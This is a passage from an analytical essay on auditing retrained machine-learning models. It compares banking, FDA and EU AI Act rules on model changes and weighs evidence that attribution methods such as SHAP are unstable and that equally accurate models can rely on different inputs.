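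Unlike the 2011 text, the 2026 text names explanation methods. Where evaluating a model's theoretical construction is impractical, a bank may use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. A bank can therefore choose the comparison and never examine what drives the model's output. The 2026 text also omits the earlier instructions to run and repeat sensitivity analysis. Neither version required banks to test whether a retrained model still produced its scores for the same reasons, but the 2011 version came closer to requiring this.

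The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most for banks with over $30 billion in assets. The cut-off was $1 billion in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), the agency's edition of the 2011 text. Under either document, a smaller bank could still fall within scope if its use of models was complex or risky enough.

The new guidance is explicitly non-binding, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate change from the agencies' earlier practice, since examiners had long treated the 2011 text as if it were law. Supervisors can still act when poor model management leads to legal violations or unsafe practices. The OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit-scoring models.

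The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It still covers conventional machine-learning models, including credit scores. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask banks about their use of AI.

### Medical devices and changes planned in advance

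The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a manufacturer to make a new marketing submission before selling an authorised device with a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This requirement would make frequent retraining impractical. Under a December 2022 law, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

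The FDA published its final guidance on change control plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. A plan is optional and has three parts.

The *description of modifications* lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, recommends a limited number of specific, testable changes. One suitable change is retraining on new data to improve performance, provided that the data come from the intended patients and use the same type of input signal. Another is retraining on a larger dataset for a particular group of patients so that the device can serve that group. The manufacturer also states whether people or software will carry out each update.

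The *modification protocol* covers how the manufacturer will manage the data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and deliver the update. It includes acceptance criteria that the manufacturer sets before making the change. The FDA suggests a table that links every planned change to the parts of the protocol that apply to it.

The *impact assessment* sets out the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol will limit the risks. The manufacturer compares each modified version with the original, unmodified device. This is stricter than comparing each version with the one before it, which could miss small losses that add up over several versions.

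The FDA officials illustrated the procedure with an imaging system that highlights possible cancers in real time. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model for speed as long as sensitivity (the share of cancers the system highlights) and specificity (the share of harmless tissue it leaves unmarked) stay above set levels. The manufacturer retrains the model on images collected and analysed under the protocol. The new version processes images 20 per cent faster, and its accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original's. The plan covers this retraining, so the manufacturer records it in its quality system and makes no new submission.

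Suppose the plan sets a floor of 90 per cent for sensitivity, and another retraining makes the system 30 per cent faster but lowers sensitivity to 88 per cent. The plan lists retraining for speed, but it does not cover this version, which fails the protocol's criteria. The manufacturer can keep the old version, and the FDA would not count that as a departure from the plan. To sell the faster version, it would most likely need a new submission. If it released that version without one, the device would generally become "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction. The FDA's advice on writing a plan is not binding, but a manufacturer that relies on an authorised plan has to follow that plan.

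In the webinar's example of a change outside the plan, the manufacturer wants to use the system with a different dose of its imaging drug. The change could affect safety and the plan does not mention it, so the manufacturer has to make a new submission however well the model performs.

The acceptance criteria in the lesion example measure only performance, so a retrained detector could pass even if the reasons for its output had changed. For example, if many of the new training images come from a hospital where staff mark suspicious areas before imaging, the detector might learn to respond to the marks. The FDA recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites, and the detector would do badly on images from hospitals that don't use marks. A performance test on well-chosen data can therefore detect some of the problems that a causal test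 would, but it would miss this one if all the test hospitals also marked suspicious areas. A manufacturer could add its own criterion, such as requiring that the output stay the same when a mark is removed, but the four areas that the FDA lists for the protocol do not include such a test.

The plan also requires much of the work to be done earlier. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that authorisation takes substantial upfront effort, and doubts whether manufacturers will make changes any faster. The firm also thinks the FDA's reliance on individual consultations could lead to inconsistent advice and deter some companies.

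### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), the provider of a high-risk system must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. Systems that score people's creditworthiness are on the high-risk list, and their providers carry out the assessment themselves.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines this as a change, made after the system is on the market or in use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn after release is not substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the original assessment and described it in the technical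 documentation.

The exemption resembles the American plan for medical devices, except that no regulator has to approve a credit scorer's list of planned changes. Which versions are exempt therefore depends largely on how the list is worded. Suppose the lender's documentation plans monthly refits on new borrowers, with the same inputs and settings, and allows any version to be released if its accuracy stays above a floor. Version B would then be a planned change. If the documentation also required the effect of the postcode index to stay below 0.05, B would fall outside the plan, and the lender would have to work out whether B still complied with the Act.

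The Act comes closer than the American rules to regulating the reasons for a model's output. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for possible biases, document the system's general logic and main design choices, and make the system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output. But the performance requirements concern accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider can meet all these duties without running a causal test, either at first release or after retraining.

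None of the high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list, such as credit scoring and hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

### Can a lender recognise a material change without an audit?

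The main objection to all such rules is that an organisation may need the audit to find out whether the change was material. The developers of version B used the same method and newer data, so they would call the change small, and only a causal test would show otherwise. The EU definition has the same problem, because a provider often can't tell whether an unplanned change affects compliance until it has tested for it. Under the formula, the lender is supposed to decide whether to audit based on p, which it doesn't know.

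The best reply is that computers can run the causal tests on every version, and people need to step in only when a result crosses a threshold they set beforehand. With 10,000 saved applicants and 20 inputs, setting each input to two values requires 400,000 scores, which an ordinary computer can produce in seconds for a linear model. To choose the threshold, the lender can retrain A several times on different samples of its old borrowers. If the postcode effect never moves by more than 0.03, an alarm at 0.05 should rarely go off without cause, but version B, with an effect of 0.5, would trigger it.

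I think this reply succeeds for credit models, but it gives up part of the original position.

Every version now gets a causal test, and only the time reviewers spend is proportional to the size of the change. Supporters of testing every version could accept most of that. The remaining disagreement is whether a person must read the results if none crosses a threshold. None of the American or European rules requires the automatic test, so a lender could follow them and still release B without learning that its scores depend on the address.

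Small changes can also accumulate. If the postcode effect grows by 0.04 at each monthly refresh, no version differs from the previous one by as much as 0.05, but after a year the effect is 0.48. The lender should therefore compare each version with the last one it audited in full, which would trigger the alarm in the second month. The FDA similarly wants manufacturers to use the unmodified device as their baseline.

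An automatic test also covers only what someone thought to include. If it reports only average effects, for example, it can miss new effects that cancel out across groups of applicants. A full audit at a fixed interval, as in the 2011 banking guidance or New York City's annual audits of hiring tools, limits how long such a change can go unnoticed.

The lender can also fully audit a random sample of apparently minor refreshes to estimate how often the automatic test misses something. If 30 audits find nothing, the lender can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 10 per cent. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, it would need about 300 clean audits, more than most lenders could do in a year.

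Developers who want to release a new version have a reason to set the thresholds high. In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC made model owners responsible for reporting changes and expected internal auditors to check that validation took place on time. A lender could let the independent reviewers who investigate alarms set the thresholds. But these reviewers would also have some incentive to set them too high, since every alarm means more work for them. This is another reason to fix the thresholds in advance.

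Splitting the audit works less well for language models. A credit model has a fixed list of inputs, but a language model receives free text, so the auditor has to decide which features of the text to vary. A short automatic test may miss most of what fine-tuning changed, so a developer has less reason to call a round of fine-tuning minor.

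## The case against relying on explanations to approve a release

To approve or reject a release, a lender compares a measurement with a limit, so it needs to know how far off the measurement could be. It can estimate this for accuracy. If a model classifies 90 per cent of 10,000 independent test cases correctly, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. Most explanation methods do not come with an error estimate, so a rule that blocks a release when the postcode's attribution rises by more than 0.1 has unknown rates of false alarms and misses. The thresholds in Delta-Audit have the same weakness.

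Some sceptics see a more basic problem than missing error bars. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody has defined the right answer for most attribution methods, and without one an explanation's error can't be measured. Researchers tend to start with an algorithm and then look for uses. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the complicated one near a single case, but its inventors did not define which inputs it should highlight.

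Sceptics also have practical objections: explanation methods disagree about the same model, attributions change with small perturbations or a new random seed, and tests on correlated inputs can rely on cases that never occur.

### Methods that disagree about one model

Two variants of SHAP scored the postcode index at 0 and 0.45 for the same applicant under version A. Such conflicts seem common. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which 84 per cent of practitioners had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

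Elangovan and Ting argue that a claim that a model's explanations are stable is incomplete without the name of the attribution method, just as a claim of statistical significance is incomplete without the name of the test. They trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including pneumonia, tuberculosis and normal. For the first ten passes through the data, they trained only the final part of each network, then they fine-tuned deeper layers for ten more. They compared the networks at pass 8 and pass 19, using 2,430 test images that all three had classified correctly at both points.

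Two methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, produced heat maps of the regions that mattered to each prediction. To measure overlap, Elangovan and Ting divided the area highlighted at both points by the area highlighted at either. They also computed the correlation between the two maps:

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
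| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

If a hospital required an overlap of at least 0.7, InceptionV3 would pass with LayerCAM and fail with Grad-CAM++. Only the top two networks change places between the methods, and ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap with both, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the result when they call it a complete reversal. Ranking the networks by correlation instead of overlap does reverse the order completely, whichever method the hospital uses. Stability therefore depends on the measure of similarity as well as on the model and the method.

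The experiment doesn't show which heat map was more accurate. The networks also improved between the two points, so some of the change in the maps may correctly reflect what fine-tuning did. Both methods use gradients, so the experiment also doesn't show how much they would disagree with occlusion or SHAP.

Elangovan and Ting argue that there is no agreed way to choose the best explanation method for a model. They want researchers to report at least two methods with different mathematical foundations, and makers of medical devices to name their method in regulatory submissions and revalidate if they change it. Naming the method in advance at least stops a developer from trying several and reporting the most flattering one.

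### Noise from the method and differences from training

An exact Shapley value requires a calculation for every subset of the other inputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each input added. Many versions of SHAP therefore estimate the values from random samples, so a second run can give a different answer. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a neural network that rejected a loan applicant with high confidence. For the same network, applicant and prediction, one run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, checking-account status and credit history highest.

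Hwang and colleagues separated this noise from the effect of training. They held the trained model fixed and changed the sample of background cases that SHAP uses to fill in absent inputs, then held the explainer's settings fixed and retrained with new seeds. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than the explainer on their small datasets (392 and 988 records), while the explainer caused more on the large ones (about 45,000 records each). The separation is imperfect because they could not fully control another source of randomness inside SHAP.

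An auditor can reduce the explainer's noise by using a larger background sample, but this takes considerable computing time. With 100 background cases, explaining 9,000 predictions from one credit dataset took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (Lin and Wang, 2025) reports an experiment with 100 gradient-boosted models trained on data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card accounts, changing only the training seed. The models were almost equally good at separating defaulters from the rest. When inputs were ranked by SHAP importance, the customer's credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. But one input from the middle of the list, an indicator of revolving credit use in August 2005, took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Overall agreement between the rankings was still 0.98 out of 1, so a lender that checked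 only this figure would have missed the instability in the middle of the list.

Changing the type of model can change even the inputs that an explanation ranks highest. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares models that predict how goods will travel. Their accuracies differ by less than four percentage points, but their lists of the top five inputs have an average overlap score of 0.44, which corresponds to roughly three shared inputs out of five.

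Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that correlated inputs make some of this instability unavoidable. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio carry nearly the same information, and the model relies more on income after some training runs and more on the ratio after others. The ranking of the two inputs must then change between runs, unless it misdescribes some of the models or leaves the inputs tied. They also report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets, but the paper is a preprint and the figure needs independent checking.

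If SHAP produces two different attributions for the same trained model, at least one contains measurement error, but attributions that differ between training runs may both be right, because the runs produced different functions. If the postcode effect is 0 with one seed and 0.5 with another, the lender has two different models and can choose which to release. This variation discredits a general statement such as "our credit model relies mainly on income", but it also strengthens the case for testing the version the lender wants to use.

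### A reliability index for explanations

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, tried to supply the missing measurement. Their Explanation Reliability Index converts drift, the average distance between attributions before and after a small change, into a score between 0 and 1:

reliability = 1 / (1 + drift)

They compute separate scores for noise added to the inputs, duplicated inputs, shifts in the data, the passage of time in sequential data, and changes to the model. In the last, the model-evolution score, drift is the average change in attributions between successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) or between runs with different seeds.

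In the credit example, the attributions move from (1, 0) under version A to (0.5, 0.5) under version B. The straight-line distance between these points is 0.71, so the reliability score is 1/(1 + 0.71), or about 0.59. If the lender multiplied its credit scores by 100, the distance would be 71 and the reliability score about 0.01. A fixed pass mark is therefore meaningful only if the auditor also fixes the scale and the distance measure.

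Sengupta and colleagues tested several attribution methods on brain recordings, activity recognition from motion sensors, and electricity demand in Norway, with ten random seeds. Their benchmark gave these figures for model-evolution drift, where lower means more stable:

| Method | Brain recordings | Activity recognition | Electricity demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
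| SHAP | 0.84 | −0.29 | 0.56 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Permutation importance | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Random scores | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The random baseline did better than all four real methods on the brain and electricity data, and better than two of them on activity recognition. Sengupta and colleagues present the extreme instability of random scores as evidence that the index works. That evidence holds when they add noise to the inputs, where the random baseline's drift was between 6 and 33 while the real methods stayed below 1, but not when they change the model, which is the case that matters after retraining. SHAP's negative value also can't be right, because a distance can't be negative.

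The paper lists its own method, MCIR, with zero drift throughout, but this follows from how MCIR is constructed, not from an experiment. The paper also points out that an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score but is useless. In a simulated test of choosing between checkpoints of an electricity model, the index selected the same checkpoint as the ordinary measure of prediction error, which shows that it did no harm there but not that it improved the choice.

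Explanations should change when the model's reasons change, as they do from A to B. The larger problem for an audit is that the index counts this correct change as unreliability and gives a low score. A lender that chose its attribution method by the model-evolution score could end up with the method least able to detect a new dependence on postcode.

### Correlated inputs

A causal test avoids most of these difficulties because it measures the function directly, but when inputs are correlated it can rely on combinations that hardly ever occur. In the credit example, a test might set the postcode index to one standard deviation above average for an applicant whose income is one standard deviation below average. If the inputs follow a joint normal distribution, fewer than one person in 100,000 with that income lives in an area that rich.

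Standard plots that average a model's output over altered customer records have the same problem. In an article for the Wharton School, Huang and Hooker report that an insurance-pricing model can come to look neutral on these plots while its prices barely change.

Correlation can also mislead an auditor about what a dependence means. Haufe and colleagues discuss suppressor variables, inputs that carry no information about the outcome but help the model clean up another input. Suppose applicants report their income after rent, and their real capacity to repay equals that figure plus the local rent level. Suppose also that repayment capacity has nothing to do with where people live. The best model adds the two inputs:

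score = income after rent + local rent level = repayment capacity

The model uses local rent to cancel an effect of location on reported income, so average scores are the same in every area. A causal test would find that one more unit of rent raises the score by 1, and an auditor might wrongly report that the model favours people in expensive areas. The test is right about the function, but the auditor would need to know how the data arose to interpret the result. Haufe and colleagues show that SHAP, LIME and several other popular methods also give importance to suppressors, such as rent in this example.

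### What sceptics would measure instead

One alternative is to ignore explanations and compare outcomes across groups. Huang and Hooker recommend examining a model's actual outputs for defined groups of customers, such as age bands or locations. This test uses real cases and has a known sampling error. The difference in approval rates has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points if one group has 2,000 applicants, the other has 500 and both rates are near 50 per cent.

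The model that corrects for rent would pass an outcome test. The same test would detect little of the change from A to B. In areas one standard deviation richer than average, the mean scores are close, at 0.9 under A and 0.95 under B, because income already varies with postcode. But the two versions decide differently for roughly 7 per cent of applicants, and someone whom B rejects because of an address may have a legitimate complaint even if the averages differ little.

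Another alternative is to use a model that people can read, as Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. If the lender's model is a short sum of weighted inputs, anyone can see that postcode has a weight of 0 in version A and 0.5 in version B, without sampling or attributions. I would prefer such a model for a lender's scorecard if it predicts about as well as the alternatives.

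Haufe and colleagues object that simple models still mislead people who don't know how the data arose. The rent example is a linear model with only two inputs, yet its weight on local rent is easy to misread. An interpretable model shows what the function depends on, but not why that dependence helps to predict the outcome. Rudin's advice is also hard to follow when the product has to analyse images or write text, because nobody has a short, readable model that does those jobs as well as a large neural network.

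Sceptics can also make random changes to inputs and count the changed decisions. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, describe a test that works for any classifier. The auditor draws pairs of cases at random that differ only in the input of interest, such as postcode, and looks for a pair with different decisions. If a share ε of all such pairs would get different decisions, the chance of finding none in n draws is

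(1 − ε)^n

As with the random sample of minor refreshes, about 300 clean results let the lender be 95 per cent confident that the true share is below 1 per cent. This bound applies only to the population of pairs that the auditor samples, so if most of those pairs are unrealistic, it may not hold for realistic ones.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) recommends querying the model repeatedly about a precisely stated question, which is itself a causal test. Much of the case against relying on explanations therefore applies to attributions and not to the experimental half of a causal audit.

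### How far the reply goes

Defenders of explanations can require agreement between methods, estimate the noise from reseeded models, and confirm every important finding with a causal test.

Agreement is the weakest of these safeguards, because many methods share the same blind spot. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for reasonably flexible models, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model would respond to a change. A model with one input is enough to illustrate why. Compare two scoring rules, with income x measured from a baseline of 0:

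- rule 1: f(x) = x
- rule 2: f(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both rules give a score of 0 at the baseline and 1 to an applicant with income x = 1, so occlusion, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give income an attribution of 1 in both cases. But if the applicant's income rises to 1.1, the score rises to 1.1 under rule 1 and falls to 0.88 under rule 2. The three methods agree without showing whether earning more would help the applicant, which two direct queries to the model would show. Disagreement between methods is more useful to an auditor than agreement, since it identifies inputs that need a direct test.

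The lender can get a proper noise estimate for comparing versions by retraining A on the same data with, say, 20 different seeds and measuring the postcode effect in each copy. Suppose the effects average 0 and have a standard deviation of 0.02. If they are roughly normal, the effect in another copy should fall within about 0.04 of zero 95 per cent of the time. Version B's effect of 0.5 is far outside this range, so the lender can rule out the seed as the explanation.

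The true standard deviation could be nearly three times the estimate from five copies of the model, but only about one and a half times the estimate from 20. The seed has no effect on a method such as ordinary linear regression, so the lender can refit the model on resampled records instead. *RoSHAP* (2026) uses this kind of resampling to estimate a distribution of attributions, so that an auditor can report a range for each input.

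Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models. The average is stable, but it describes what the training procedure tends to produce. The lender releases a single model, which may rely on postcode even if the average shows no such reliance. For the same reason, a postcode effect of 0.03 in the new version is real even if it lies within the range of the reseeded copies. The lender can use the noise estimate to judge whether the new data probably caused the effect, but still has to decide whether an effect of that size is acceptable.

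Some properties of an explanation can also be estimated with a guaranteed margin of error. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that hides every input except those an explanation selects, reveals a few of the hidden inputs at random, and records how often the prediction stays the same. With 738 random trials, the estimate is within 5 percentage points of the true rate with at least 95 per cent confidence, whatever the model. This meets the demand for a known error, but a high rate does not establish that the explanation selected the right inputs.

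Explanations can also reduce the number of queries a causal audit needs. Yadav and colleagues show that one query is enough to tell whether a given input matters to a linear classifier, provided its owner truthfully supplies the nearest case that would get the opposite decision. The nearest such case differs only in income for version A, but equally in income and postcode for version B.

A causal test then confirms or refutes a specific suspicion, and the auditor can restrict it to realistic values. In the credit example, the auditor could move each applicant's postcode index from one standard deviation below the value that income predicts to one standard deviation above. This raises B's score by 0.44 and leaves A's unchanged. If the correlation between the inputs were 0.99, the same test would raise B's score by only 0.14, which would be easier to overlook. As two inputs become more closely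 correlated, a realistic test separates them less well, and it matters more if a later group of applicants breaks the pattern.

The reply does not answer the objection about correctness. Neither agreement nor reseeding can determine what the right attribution would have been, so a lender should not approve a release merely because the attributions look normal, though it can reasonably use them to choose which causal tests to run. The reply does not resolve the rent example either, since a causal test can establish that the score depends on location without showing whether the dependence is unfair.

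Developers of large language models may be able to repeat a short round of fine-tuning with several seeds, but few could afford to repeat all of pre-training 20 times to estimate the noise.

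## Whether a model's reasons change when its accuracy does not

Organisations nearly always measure a model's accuracy again after retraining, but a causal test may also need repeating, because a new version can predict as well as the old one while relying on its inputs to different degrees. The two versions of the lender's credit model show that this is possible in principle. Advocates of testing every version think it is common in practice, while relying on performance tests alone assumes that it is rare.

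### Equal scores from different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022; first posted in 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models can behave very differently in use, though developers often treat them as interchangeable. The held-out cases usually come from the same source as the training cases and contain the same correlations, so if two inputs are correlated, a model can use either one and get much the same test score.

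D'Amour and colleagues use an epidemic to illustrate the problem. In a standard model, infections at first grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Nobody could therefore use the first weeks of data to tell daily rates of 0.3 and 0.1 from rates of 0.4 and 0.2. But infections peak at about 30 per cent of the population under the first pair and about 15 per cent under the second.

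For the lender, it is possible to calculate how far reliance can move before accuracy suffers. Suppose repayment really depends on income alone, plus a random error with a variance of 1, and retraining moves an amount δ of weight from income to the postcode index. If ρ is the correlation between the two inputs, the average squared error of the predictions becomes

1 + 2δ²(1 − ρ)

A lender that tolerates a 1 per cent rise in this error would accept the following shifts:

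| Correlation between income and postcode | Largest shift in weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 |

So stable accuracy limits how much the reasons can change, but the limit is loose when inputs are highly correlated. The change from A to B, a shift of 0.5 at a correlation of 0.9, raises the error by 5 per cent. If the lender tests each version on a separate sample of borrowers, each sample needs nearly 7,000 cases for a rise that small to exceed two standard errors.

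The Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes differences in these models' predictions from differences in the inputs they rely on, called "decision-basis multiplicity". A causal audit measures decision-basis multiplicity. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a systematic review, reports that models in the set often produce conflicting attributions. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity disagree about which genes matter.

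### Stress tests on a hospital model

In one experiment that came close to a causal audit, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from hospital records. On ordinary test data, the models scored between 34.59 and 36.61 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct.

The researchers then changed the recorded time of day and the mix of laboratory tests in the patients' records. Both depend partly on how a hospital organises its work, and another hospital might do its blood tests at a different hour. The changes flipped some decisions from "at risk" to "not at risk" and others the opposite way. The decisions that flipped overlapped little between two models that differed only in their random seed. A hospital that had audited one model would therefore have had little idea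 which patients the other would misjudge after a change of schedule.

A model trained without the time of day scored about as well as the others. The developers could have removed this input with almost no drop in score, but the ordinary test gave them no reason to remove it.

The 15 scores differ by two points, which may be too much to count as equal accuracy. The same paper reports a closer match among copies of BERT, an early language model from Google. Their accuracy at working out whom a pronoun referred to ranged only from 0.960 to 0.965, but a measure of their reliance on associations between gender and occupation varied nearly twofold, from 0.26 to 0.51.

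### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments confirm that equal test scores can hide large differences, and suggest some conditions under which the differences shrink.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, changing only the seed. On similar held-out recordings, the share of words the six versions got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, it varied by 8.57 points. The version with the lowest error rate on the audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice. For Black speakers in another dataset, the group the model served worst, the error rate varied by 4.68 points between seeds.

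All six versions started from identical parameters. Fine-tuning from the previous version, which many organisations do to save money, therefore does not guarantee similar behaviour. But Ginjala and colleagues measured the models' errors, not what the models relied on, so their result shows only that accuracy on familiar data is a weak guide to behaviour on unfamiliar data.

They also compared the effect of the seed with the effect of how strongly the model compresses its audio input, using 30 measures of unequal treatment. The seed mattered more on 23 of the measures with 460 hours of training data, but on only 6 with 960 hours of more varied recordings. The amount of data can't fully explain this difference, because the seed effect grew between 100 and 460 hours of the cleaner recordings.

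Another limit comes from *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), in which researchers trained small language models with three seeds under 96 configurations and tested them on 34 points of grammar. Disagreement between seeds averaged 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a median of 0.020, and tended to be highest on grammar points that the models had learned badly. However, training directly rewards correct grammar, while nothing in the lender's training data rewards ignoring the postcode.

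How much a model's explanations drift can depend heavily on the data, even when the attribution method stays the same. *LAMDA* (2025) uses SHAP to identify the hundred most important inputs of malware detectors and compares them from one month to the next. The list stayed relatively stable on one collection of Android apps and changed a lot on another. A single figure for explanation drift is unlikely to hold across applications.

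A small university pilot study tested this directly on credit data. The researchers trained a random forest on a well-known benchmark dataset, then simulated changes in the applicants, how their characteristics relate to creditworthiness, and the amount of noise. They retrained the model on the altered data and compared it with the original on the same unseen applicants. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the inputs that SHAP ranked highest, and the weight it gave them, changed noticeably.

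The pilot shows that the pattern can occur with credit records, but not how common it is, because the study covers one dataset and one type of model, and the researchers chose the size of the simulated changes. They also altered the relationship between the inputs and repayment, so a good model should have changed its reasons. Anyone repeating the study would want reseeded copies of the original model for comparison.

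### An old explanation tested on a new fraud detector

If retraining changes a model's reasons, the old explanation will be partly wrong about what drives the output. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, by Ozechi, tries to measure how wrong, using a public dataset of payment transactions with 376 inputs. The fraud detector is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags transactions that take few splits to separate from the rest. It is trained without the fraud labels.

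Ozechi trained one detector on the earliest 60 per cent of the transactions and divided the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054 transactions each. In each window, between 54 and 70 per cent of the inputs had a significantly different distribution than in the training period. Statistical tests found no change in how the inputs related to fraud, so this was data drift only.

Ozechi used a small causal test to measure fidelity, which is how well an explanation picks out the inputs that drive the score. For each transaction, the test replaced the explanation's five highest-ranked inputs with their median values from the training period and recorded the relative change in the score. For the original detector, the average change fell by 9.1 per cent, from 3.49 per cent in the first window to 3.17 per cent in the last.

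Ozechi did not change the detector, so that decline does not mean that the detector's reasons changed. The transactions had changed, and the explanations spread importance over more inputs, so the top five inputs probably accounted for less of the score.

The comparison with retrained detectors is more relevant. For each window, Ozechi retrained the detector on all the data so far and tested two explanations on it. Replacing the five inputs listed in the retrained detector's own explanation changed the score by 3.6 to 4.1 per cent. Replacing the five listed in the original detector's explanation changed it by 2.7 to 3.0 per cent, and replacing five random inputs changed it by about 0.2 per cent. The old explanation was much better than a random choice of inputs, but clearly worse than a new explanation.

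Ozechi states in the text that the new explanation has an advantage of about 25 to 30 per cent. The ratios in the results, 0.72 to 0.77, imply that the old explanation moved the score 23 to 28 per cent less than the new one, or equivalently that the new one moved it about 30 to 39 per cent more than the old one.

The gap did not grow from window to window, as it probably would have if drift had caused it. A fixed gap looks more like a result of retraining, since any explanation computed from a forest's own random splits has an advantage on that forest. Retraining on the original data with a new seed would have tested this, but the study has no such control.

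The original detector also became less accurate, as its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Ozechi acknowledges that detection and fidelity declined together. The study therefore supports producing new explanations after retraining, but it is not an example of a model's reasons changing while its accuracy stays stable.

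### Advice that stops working after retraining

A rejected applicant may spend months acting on an explanation. The advice is usually a counterfactual explanation, which *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) defines as the closest version of the applicant's record that would have received the opposite decision. Because this version is the closest, it only just qualifies for approval, and a small change to the model can lead to its rejection.

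Advice based on one version of the lender's model can fail under the next. Suppose again that the lender approves everyone with an above-average score. Version A rejects an applicant whose income is 0.3 standard deviations below average and whose postcode index is 0.6 below. The lender advises raising income by 0.3. By the time the applicant has done so, version B is in use and rejects them again, with a score of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.3. Under version B, the applicant would have needed to raise their original income by 0.9.

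Most rejected applicants would fare no better. If everyone whom A rejects raises their income to just above the average without moving, B approves only those in areas with an above-average index, or about 14 per cent of the group if the inputs are normally distributed. The two versions disagree about roughly 7 per cent of all applicants, yet the advice fails for about 86 per cent of those who follow it exactly. If the lender had told them to aim for half a standard deviation above the average, about 41 per cent would succeed, but each would have to raise their income by much more.

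Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, start from a similar case, in which an update makes the credit score, and no longer a low salary, the main reason for rejection. Their remedy is to train the model so that later retraining changes its explanations less. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that when a developer fine-tunes a neural network on shifted data,

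change in parameters ≤ √(L × d / γ) + C

Here d is the distance between the old and new datasets, L measures how sensitive the old model is to small changes in its inputs, and C is a small constant. The developer controls γ, the strength of weight decay, which is a penalty on large parameters. Quadrupling γ halves the first term. Another result links the change in parameters to the change in explanations. This link is weaker for models with smoother curves.

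In practice, they recommend three things:

- the strongest weight decay that does not reduce accuracy
- softplus, a smooth function, inside the network in place of the more common ReLU, which has a sharp corner
- fine-tuning the old model instead of retraining from scratch

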